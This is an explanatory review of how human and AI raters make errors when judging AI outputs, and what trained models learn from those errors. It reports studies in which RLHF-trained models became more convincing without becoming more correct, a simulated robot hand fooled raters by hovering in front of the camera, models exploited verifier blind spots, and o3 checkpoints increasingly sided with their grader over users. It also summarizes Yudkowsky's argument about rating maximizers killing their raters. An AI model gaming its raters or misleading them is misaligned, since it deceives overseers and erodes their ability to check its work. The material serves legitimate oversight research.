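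This test can miss two opposing camps. When the ten raters judge only pairs that differ in length, the correlation between their choices is 0.64 within a camp and −0.64 between camps. The two largest eigenvalues are 6.76 and 0.36, a ratio of 19, so the test finds one consensus. This happens because the three raters in the minority give nearly the opposite of the majority's answers, and a single pattern can describe both camps. If half the items depend on accuracy instead, the camps' agreement on those items cancels their disagreement on length, and the correlation between camps is zero. The eigenvalues become 4.84 and 2.28, and the ratio of 2.1 correctly suggests more than one consensus.

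Negative competence estimates can reveal opposing camps, but only if the software preserves the sign. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) uses the absolute value, which would give the three dissenters the same competence as the seven. It applies the theory to the World Values Survey in ten countries and to answers from ten language models. The models' consensus matched people's on 80% to 88% of the questions about corruption, but on only 36% to 48% of those about science and technology. Even there, the models agreed with one another more than people did. A panel of language models could therefore make a question look settled when people disagree about it.

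Later versions of the theory estimate several consensuses directly. *The Interval Consensus Model* describes a version that sorts people into groups, each with its own set of answers. In the example, such a model could give all ten raters an accuracy of 0.9, measured against their own group's answers. Carpenter (2023), in *Large language model alignment "bias" and cultural consensus theory*, suggests applying this approach to chatbots, since developers must choose some point of view when they train one.

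Carpenter also notes that the same kind of model could separate spammers from raters who make an honest effort. But the model can show only that a second group exists in the data, not whether it is a community with different values, a set of spammers, or people who share a false belief about physics.

### Data that can tell the causes apart

Developers can distinguish more of these cases by collecting different data. The table shows what to expect from each.

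| Cause | Same item again | Clearer or reworded instructions | Reason the rater gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different values | Same choice | Same choice | Names a different priority |
| Different readings of the criterion | Same choice | Choice may change | Shows what the rater took the criterion to mean |
| Both answers acceptable | Choice may change | Choice may change | Accepts both |
| No opinion | Changes about half the time | Changes about half the time | Vague or missing |
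| Careless slip | Usually corrected | Usually corrected | Does not support the choice |
| Sincere mistake | Same choice | Same choice | Relies on a false claim |

Raters' choices are most informative when read alongside their stated reasons. If a rater always picks the longer answer about Schrödinger's cat, even when its physics is wrong, the reason "it explains more" suggests a preference for detail, while "it gives the correct physics" shows that the rater made a mistake.

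In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four raters labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label in writing. Two months later they reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. A label is probably an error if the rater who gave it now rejects it, and may be a valid reading if that rater still accepts it. The number of pairs with more than one label fell after the raters reviewed their own work, and fell further after they reviewed one another's.

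In Chew and colleagues' analysis of these data, the error rate depended heavily on how error was defined. For a typical rater and item, the chance that a label differed from the consensus was about 18%, while the chance that raters later rejected their own label was about 7%. The second figure is uncertain because there were only four raters, and it could be anywhere from 2% to 21%. The odds of differing from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, although the researchers identified ambiguity partly from the labels themselves. The odds that raters would reject their own labels were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Many of the apparent errors on these items were therefore labels that the raters still defended.

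Chew and colleagues also propose a test for whether a task has one shared truth. It models the chance that reviewer $k$ accepts the label that rater $i$ gave to item $j$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = \alpha + u_i + v_k + w_j + z_{ik}$$

The terms stand for the original rater, the reviewer, the item and the pairing of rater and reviewer. If acceptance varies mostly between items, some items are hard for everyone, which is consistent with one truth. If it varies mostly between raters and pairings, some people consistently accept each other's reasoning and reject other people's, which suggests several truths. The test can't rule out that two people accept each other's labels because they share a mistake.

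Simple checks are fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to find people who answer at random but not to rank the rest. If a rater's true rate of giving the same answer is 70%, the rate measured from 20 repeats will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. For important datasets, they suggest also rewording 10% to 15% of the items. Some raters should see the original wording twice, so that developers can subtract the changes in answers that happen without rewording.

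All these checks require developers to record who gave each rating. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* found that raters differed consistently in which neighbouring emotions they merged, a pattern that cannot be detected without rater identifiers. Developers also need to record why labels are missing. One rater in that study named a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and it was impossible to tell from the records whether this person saw no emotion in the rest or skipped them.

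## What a trained model learns from rater errors

Repeated items and written reasons help developers find labels that are probably wrong, but some errors will stay in the data. A model trained on that data may copy them or average them out. Researchers disagree about which to expect, partly because they have different kinds of error in mind.

### Two arguments about wrong labels

Neural networks can learn well even when most of their training labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network still recognized 91% of new digits. Of every 101 labels for a given digit, about 11 are correct (the original and about ten of the random ones), while each of the nine wrong digits gets about 10. With enough data,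 a network can detect this small difference. Reaching 90% accuracy took 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50.

In another test, Rolnick and colleagues spread the wrong labels unevenly. They added 20 wrong or random labels for each correct one, with more going to the digits that networks most often confuse with the true digit. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label became almost as common as the correct one.

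*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks trained on labels with symmetric noise approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, without any correction for the noise. This holds if the noise rate is below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of possible labels, so the limit is 50% for two labels and 90% for ten. If rater errors were like this, training would need more data, but the model would eventually learn the same thing.

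In point 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". On his account, a model that learns to predict their ratings perfectly also learns which wrong answers they rate highly. He argues that an AI that perfectly maximized those ratings would kill the raters.

Both arguments can be right because they assume different kinds of error. In the digit experiments, a wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the particular image, and the correct label was always the most common. If raters instead labelled every 7 that had a crossbar as a 4, the correct label would never appear on those images, and a network that can detect crossbars would learn the mistake.

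Yudkowsky's argument also requires that raters' errors are regular, that the model learns them, that some process searches for answers that exploit them, and that the result is fatal. Experiments with current models can test the second and third conditions but cannot settle the last, which concerns far more powerful systems. Even if the errors are regular, the model may not learn them, because with a limited number of ratings the correct rule may be easier to learn than the raters' mistakes.

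### Weak labels with the same accuracy

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested what a strong model learns from a weaker rater. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained a small language model on true labels, used it to label new items, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on true labels to see how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

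$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{rater's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with true labels} - \text{rater's accuracy}}$$

If the rater is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the same model trained on true labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the rater and the model trained on true labels. A student that imitated the rater perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

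On language tasks such as judging sentiment, a GPT-4-level student typically recovered about half the gap when its rater was at the much weaker level of GPT-2. But on the task closest to training a reward model, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%.

The appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* isolates the effect of error structure. Burns and colleagues represented each science question as a long list of numbers taken from inside a language model. The rater was a simple classifier that used only the first part of the list. The student used the whole list, so it could reproduce every one of the rater's errors. When trained on the rater's labels, the student did little better than the rater.

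The researchers then replaced these labels with true labels and flipped enough of them at random to give the same accuracy. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a classifier that used 300 numbers. The student became about as accurate as the classifier's unflipped labels, because it averaged out the random errors and kept the ones it could predict.

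A test on ordinary language tasks gave the same general result. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate by flipping labels on random items, on the longest or shortest items, or on the items where a strong model was most or least confident. The students' accuracy varied widely between the sets. Students quickly learned the errors when these fell on the longest items, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

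In the most extreme test, the researchers made the rater's label trivial to copy by adding a sentence to each item that gave the rater's opinion and asked for the student's own. Students then recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% without the sentence.

### Why larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger student models agreed with their raters' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though a model that can represent more patterns should be able to copy more errors. The larger models had probably learned more about the tasks before they saw any of the rater's labels, so the correct rule may have been easier for them to learn than the errors of a small rater model.

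The students still copied some of their raters' mistakes. If a rater is right on 70% of items in a task with two labels, a perfect student would agree with that rater on exactly 70% of items. The students' agreement with their raters was often noticeably higher than the raters' accuracy. In the reward modelling task, students with much weaker raters often improved at first and then got worse, even before finishing one pass through the data. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student fitted to the rater's labels should copy them perfectly.

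One remedy rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the weakest rater and the largest student, this raised median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It works only if the student already tends towards the right answer, and it helped much less when the item included the rater's label.

Human raters may be easier for a model to copy than small language models are, because a model trained on much of what people have written has seen many examples of what people find convincing and how they go wrong. Burns and colleagues list this as a major difference between their experiments, which used small models as supervisors, and the supervision of future systems. Such a model could learn to answer truthfully or to predict what a human would say. The two give the same answers wherever the raters are right, so only items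 the raters get wrong can distinguish them.

### When copying an error is expensive

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain why a student sometimes corrects its rater. Their rater is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by counting the same two words, and it then learns nothing else.

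A student that represents the meaning of a review has more difficulty copying the rule's errors. Suppose it gives the same label to ten reviews with nearly the same meaning, and the rule has mislabelled one of them. If the student copied that error, it would also mislabel the other nine, so it fits the data better by ignoring the error. If the rule has mislabelled all ten, the student can match every label by copying the error.

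For a student that always treats close paraphrases alike, Lang and colleagues proved, under certain conditions, that

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rater's error rate and $d$ is how often the student's labels differ from the rater's. $c$ measures how closely correct and incorrect labels are mixed. It is high when any large group of correctly labelled items has paraphrases among a large share of the mislabelled ones.

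The table shows the results for reviews the rule had labelled. The limits come from a tighter version of the formula, and the student's error is the highest of five runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are wrong | 11% | 33% |
| Estimated $c$ | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Calculated limit on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

The student removed most of the errors on negative reviews and none on positive ones. An average over both groups would hide this difference. The theory also applies only when the rater is right more often than wrong within each group.

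Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identified three other ways for a student to beat its rater. One arises in ridge regression, which fits a line or plane while penalizing large coefficients so that the fit doesn't follow chance patterns. A rater trained with too small a penalty picks up such patterns, and a student with its own penalty can shrink them. For example, if a single true coefficient and the rater's error both have a variance of 1, halving the rater's estimate lowers the expected squared error from 1 to 0.5, but halving it again raises the error to 0.63. They proved that a student cannot gain in this way if the rater's penalty was already at or above the best value.

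A student with a penalty better suited to the task can also beat even a rater with the best ordinary penalty. In the third case, the task has an easy part specific to it and a hard part common to many tasks. The student learns the easy part from the rater and has already learned the hard part in earlier training. A language model that has learned physics might learn from laypeople to choose the more accurate answer, and then do so better than they do. But if their labels consistently favour fluent mistakes, it could equally learn to choose the more fluent answer.

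Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, put the main idea in one formula. For a student that fits a fixed set of features and raters who give numerical labels,

$$\text{student's squared error} = A + \lVert P e \rVert^2$$

where $A$ is the error the student would make with true labels, $e$ is the raters' combined error, and $P$ keeps only the part of it that the student's features can express. In one pair of examples, the raters have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The difference depends on whether the largest component of the raters' error is one that the student can express.

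The most accurate rater is therefore not always the best one to learn from. Li and Cai also constructed two cases that have the same rater labels but require different weights. The first rater should get a weight of 5/8 in one case, and the second rater should get that weight in the other. Developers can't distinguish the two cases with any amount of unlabelled data, so they need gold items. The proofs cover simple linear students and the experiments use only artificial data, but the results agree with those of Burns and colleagues.

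### Random and structured errors in 2026 experiments

Experiments on medical images show how large the difference can be. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical pictures and their captions, to label images for training smaller networks. For comparison, they added random errors to the true labels for the same kinds of image until the error rate matched BiomedCLIP's. The table shows the results when the training data also included 100 correctly labelled images. AUC is the chance that a network scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

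| Images | Wrong labels | AUC with BiomedCLIP's errors | AUC with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 27.2% | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| Skin lesions | 20.5% | 0.605 | 0.798 |
| Chest X-rays | 28.3% | 0.619 | 0.575 |

Random errors did little harm on the tissue slides. Random flips make each label less informative, so 50,000 labels with this error rate are about as useful as 10,000 correct ones. BiomedCLIP's 50,000 labels, by contrast, held the network close to BiomedCLIP's own performance. A network trained on 5,000 correct labels alone scored 0.970, and adding BiomedCLIP's labels lowered this to 0.874.

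Random errors were worse on the X-rays because most of the diseases are rare. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease, flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 14 correct positive labels and creates about 277 false ones. BiomedCLIP gave each X-ray only a general score for looking abnormal, but that score is somewhat informative about nearly every disease. This exception should matter less for comparisons of answers, because placing the answers randomly on the screen makes "left" and "right" about equally common as true labels.

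The X-ray data also include one inverted label. Xu and colleagues used the same abnormality score for all 15 labels, including "No Finding", which means the patient looks healthy. Networks trained mainly on these labels reached an AUC of 0.284 on "No Finding", well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. With 50 correctly labelled images, adding BiomedCLIP's labels raised the average AUC over all labels by 0.09 but lowered the AUC for "No Finding".

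Using a larger student did not help on the tissue slides. With few correct labels, six networks of 8 to 89 million parameters scored within 0.024 of one another. These networks started with little or no medical knowledge that could counteract wrong labels, whereas the large language models that Burns and colleagues trained already had knowledge relevant to their tasks.

Two other studies support the finding that the structure of errors matters. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) reports that systematic errors did more damage than random ones to a program that outlines parts of the heart in ultrasound images. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) changed the labels of some short texts to the most easily confused topic, so that questions about logging in were labelled as questions about passwords. With 40% of the labels changed,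 a simple classifier based on word counts lost 35 percentage points of accuracy. The classifier was trained on fewer than 3,000 texts, far fewer per topic than the digit experiments used per digit.

### How selection increases an error

The student described so far only predicts labels. In RLHF, ratings also determine which of the model's own answers become more common, so training favours whatever raises the rating.

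Suppose an answer's rating is the sum of its true quality and a feature that raters like but shouldn't reward. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The rating then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-rated of 100 answers is rated about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.55, above the mean. Quality and the feature contribute equally to this, so each is on average about 1.77 above its own mean.

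Averaging the ratings of 25 people helps only as far as their errors are independent. If the errors have an average variance of $v$ after averaging, the expected gains are

$$\text{quality: } \frac{2.51}{\sqrt{1+v}} \qquad\qquad \text{error: } \frac{2.51\,v}{\sqrt{1+v}}$$

| Errors of the 25 raters | $v$ | Rise in quality | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.04 | 2.46 | 0.10 |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 0.42 | 2.10 | 0.89 |
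| Identical | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

With independent errors, selection gets nearly all of the 2.51 that perfect ratings would give.

Quality still rises in every row, so a shared bias does not by itself make selected answers worse than average ones. The harm depends on which feature the bias favors. Extra length wastes some of the reader's time, but hiding mistakes could do enough harm to outweigh the gain in quality.

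Rare rating errors can do more harm than their frequency suggests. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a trick that always gets the top rating. In a random sample, only 1% of ratings are wrong. But if the top-rated of 100 answers is selected, the chance that at least one contains the trick is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, so the trick wins most selections. A model trained on the winners will use it more often, and the trick will then win almost every time in the next round.

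If a faulty program instead gave the top rating to one answer in 100 at random, the fault would also decide 63% of selections. But those winning answers would have nothing in common, so the model would have no trick to learn. Selection would work less well, but it would not push the model in a particular wrong direction.

### Errors that the model can find

In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers, so it can encounter rater errors that did not occur on the original data. Researchers have studied this mostly with verifiers, which are programs or language models that mark an answer right or wrong.

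*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models to write code and randomly changed the results of the tests that determined their reward. Some of these errors affected a whole answer or a whole test, but none persisted from one round to the next. As the paper acknowledges, its controlled experiments therefore don't cover a verifier that keeps missing the same kind of error.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied blind spots by using verifiers that always gave the wrong reward to answers with a certain property. Depending on the property, training slowed, plateaued or collapsed.

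*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that the error rate matters less than whether the model can find an error and trigger it repeatedly. Random errors mostly delay learning, although they can lower the final result when training time is limited. Systematic errors that the model cannot trigger do gradual or limited damage. The worst results come from wrong answers that the verifier accepts and the model can learn to produce. The review describes the evidence as strong in a few settings and thin elsewhere.

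A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set is only a rough guide to its value in training, because the test uses answers collected beforehand, while training leads the model to produce answers that the verifier scores highly. In one case the review describes, a much more accurate verifier improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another, a language model with a checklist was less accurate than specialized reward models but trained better models.

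Raters also have blind spots. In a 2017 case, raters watched video of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked to the raters like grasping.

Wen and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect with language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Models answered questions about long texts and wrote computer programs, both before and after RLHF, and people had a few minutes to judge each output. Training made the outputs more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

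If people had accepted a larger share of wrong answers only because training corrected the obvious mistakes and left those that were harder to spot, accuracy should have improved, but it didn't. The time limits are a better reason for caution, since people with more time or better tools might have caught more errors. The result also doesn't show that the models were trying to deceive anyone, because selection for approval is enough to produce it.

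*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to favour their grader, meaning whatever assigns their reward. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. The evidence comes from a single run, but it suggests that training can teach a model to act on what it believes about its grader. Such a model could exploit a grader's mistake that it had only read about, without first finding it by chance.

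### Telling the model about the rater's errors

If a model can learn how its rater goes wrong, developers may be able to use that knowledge. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the rater to every training item. The model can then connect the rater's errors with that kind of rater instead of learning them as part of the task. When people use the model, the developers give it a description of a rater who doesn't make those errors.

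In one test, a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how easily the simulated rater could be flattered. The table shows average results over nine runs. In the middle row, the descriptions did not match the rewards.

| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
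|---|---|---|
| No description of the rater | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Mismatched descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The method worked well in six of the nine runs and failed in the other three. The task was also favourable, because honesty still received a higher reward whenever the simulated rater was hard to flatter. The model had therefore already been rewarded for honest behaviour and only had to extend it to a stricter rater.

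In the second test, every training article had a political slant. Correct descriptions raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the descriptions reversed less than half of the decline. They also have to be accurate, so developers must already know how each rater errs.

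## Rating work that the rater cannot fully check

For some tasks, a program can supply the correct answers. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. If a person misjudges the proof, the checker exposes the mistake, so developers don't need a model of that person's errors.

No program can check in this way whether a legal memo overlooks an important argument or whether an experiment supports its conclusion. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks with clear criteria "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Most people can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't state a rule for recognizing one. Models of rater error matter most for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

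### Hit rates and false alarms

Raters of long or specialized work often accept or reject one output at a time instead of comparing two. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, describes such a rater with two numbers. The hit rate $H$ is the share of faulty outputs the rater rejects, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of sound outputs the rater rejects. In the two-coin model, $H$ is the sensitivity and $F$ is one minus the specificity.

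Suppose 95% of outputs are sound, and a rater catches 40% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the average result is:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Sound | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |

The rater judges 922.5 of 1,000 outputs correctly, an accuracy of 92.25%. Accepting every output without reading it would give an accuracy of 95%. Only 20 of the rater's 67.5 flags, or about 30%, identify a real fault.

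Accuracy is the wrong measure here if missed faults do more harm than false alarms, because it counts the two as equally bad. The rater stopped 20 faults but raised 47.5 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. A false alarm might take a colleague ten minutes to recheck, while a missed fault in medical advice could injure someone.

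The two rates also separate a rater's skill from the rater's willingness to flag. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people use AI at work, gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\big]$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The sensitivity $d'$ is zero for a rater who flags at random and grows as the rater gets better at telling faulty work from sound work. The criterion $c$ is higher for a rater who needs more evidence before flagging. The rater in the example has a $d'$ of 1.39 and a $c$ of 0.95.

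The best criterion depends on how common faults are and on what each outcome is worth. A rater should flag an output when the evidence is at least this many times as likely to come from faulty work as from sound work:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{faulty})} \times \frac{V_{\text{correct acceptance}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{V_{\text{hit}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

where $V$ stands for the value of a right decision and $C$ for the cost of a wrong one. In the example the first fraction is 19. The table shows what a rater with the same $d'$ of 1.39 should do at different costs, if only the costs matter.

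| Cost of a missed fault compared with a false alarm | Faults caught | Sound work flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 8% | 0.2% | 95% |
| 5 times as high | 40% | 5% | 92% |
| 19 times as high | 76% | 24% | 76% |

A developer who pays raters for accuracy therefore encourages them to let 92% of the faults through. Paying only for the faults they catch encourages them to flag everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends mixing true but surprising statements with the errors, so that the test also penalizes false alarms.

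Language models can be too suspicious as well. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations, illustrates its measures with a model that flags 99% of faulty recommendations and 58% of sound ones. If 5% of the recommendations were faulty, only 8% of that model's flags would be correct.

Training a model can also lower a rater's hit rate even if the rater doesn't change. This happened when training made Wen and colleagues' models more convincing but no more accurate.

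### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and give more weight to information that supports what one already believes. A rater who has just read an answer from a model they know is usually right already has a belief to confirm. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects people who check a model's answers in fields they don't know.

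The reanalysis began with data from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had helped. In the reanalysis, however, longer conversations went with worse results on the factual questions. People exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they asked nothing. This pattern did not appear for questions about long stories that people didn't have time to read.

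Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model's answer. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. The person would then get 72% right (30% plus 60% of the remaining 70%) without ever finding a fault in the model's reasoning. Once a model knows everything the person knows, this strategy does no better than the model alone. The reanalysis doesn't prove that people worked this way, since harder questions could also cause both longer conversations and more mistakes.

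In a first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers chose them so that GPT-3.5, asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. People were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 69% afterwards, significantly worse than the 75% they would have reached by always accepting its direct answer. Another group first read the model's arguments for both answers and reached 73%, not significantly different from 75%.

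The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that reading both arguments did help when the model's direct answer was wrong. It also examines the 72 cases where that answer was wrong but people were right. In 20 of them, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation without later contradicting itself. In 40 others, people noticed that it contradicted itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. People would find fewer contradictions if a model's mistakes were consistent.

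The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions from the same fields over several weeks. For each question, they first estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Then they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and estimated again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and made a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

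| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accept every answer from GPT-4 | 75% |
| Read the answer, then research it | 74% |
| Read the answer, then research it with GPT-4's list of questions | 73% |
| Research without seeing an AI answer (10 people) | 73% |

Hours of research did not produce better results than simple deference. The list of questions made no significant difference overall. Results were slightly worse with the list among the first 67 people (72% against 74%) but not among the remaining 39 (75% against 74%), who worked under revised instructions and earned $15 for each correct answer. Specialists who reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

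Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. One person who accepted a wrong legal answer wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Others took the lack of contrary evidence as a sign that the answer was right.

A rater who researches an answer and finds no errors can reasonably become somewhat more confident in it, even if it turns out to be wrong. If GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, and research exposes one in five wrong answers but never casts doubt on a right one, then finding nothing raises the chance that the answer is right from 75% to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or 79%. Confirmation bias is any increase in confidence beyond this. The written comments suggest some bias, but the rise in confidence alone does not show how strong it was.

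The ten people who worked without an AI answer came from outside the randomized experiment. Two of them answered 90% and 88% of the questions correctly, better than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI answers made good researchers less accurate, but the results make it worth testing. Hiding the AI's answer may not keep it from influencing raters, because they can often guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human values. That person knows what the model will say and may be inclined to believe it because it is so often right about other things.

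### Raters who have help from AI

Developers can give raters an AI assistant, combine human and AI ratings afterwards, or do both. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried both methods at Google DeepMind, where raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers were accurate. An AI rater that could search the web was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority of the human raters were right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was lowest, the human majority was right more often than the AI rater.

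| | AI more confident (1,638 sentences) | AI less confident (280 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 92% | 60.5% |
| Majority of human raters | 82% | 71.3% |

Using the human majority for those 280 sentences and the AI rater for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI rater's work on the sentences it was less confident about. Showing search results and quoted evidence, without a verdict, raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI rater was right and did not lower it where the AI rater was wrong. Adding the AI rater's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where it was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong.

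Combined accuracy reached 91.3% when raters were shown the evidence. Practice may account for part of this gain, because people who had taken part in earlier rounds could return. In a later round, practised raters without any help brought combined accuracy to 90.3%. In that round, showing raters the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI rater's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made the results worse.

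Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including judgements of whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was being deceptive. Three people judged each item, and the study used their most common answer. One kind of help gave raters three possible answers with reasons, in random order. The other split the task into parts and filled in the ones the AI was confident about.

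| Accuracy of the human panel | No help | Three suggested answers | Task split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items that the AI got wrong | 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

With help, people were about as accurate overall but corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. They also recognized fewer unsafe plans and accepted more safe ones, as raters do when they become less willing to flag. The comparisons were not randomized, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

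On 12.7% of all items, the human panel, working without help, was right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. None of the methods for choosing between them came close to 78%. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and raters, and the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than the better of the two sources alone.

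The study also includes a measurement missing from Kohli's work on panels of language models. The error correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between people and a model. Adding people therefore helps more than adding a second model, but less than it would at the correlation of 0.1 used in the earlier example of a mixed panel. Pooling easy and hard tasks probably raised both correlations.

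Experts miss many faults too. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, experts disagreed with only 44% of the errors that the researchers planted in its output, and with 10% of its correct output. These rates are close to those in the worked example. The experts rarely acted on their doubts. They changed 21% of their own ratings where the AI's output was wrong and 17% where it was right. Training data that recorded only the final ratings would omit much of what the experts noticed.

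A rater's confidence is a poor guide to which judgements to trust. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people supervising a coding agent. They were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

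One way to preserve people's corrections is to collect their judgements before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements gave more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice.

### Whether competence on gold items carries over

Developers estimate raters' hit and false-alarm rates with gold items, which someone must be able to check. The estimates are useful for harder work only if raters who do well on checkable items also do well on items that no one can check.

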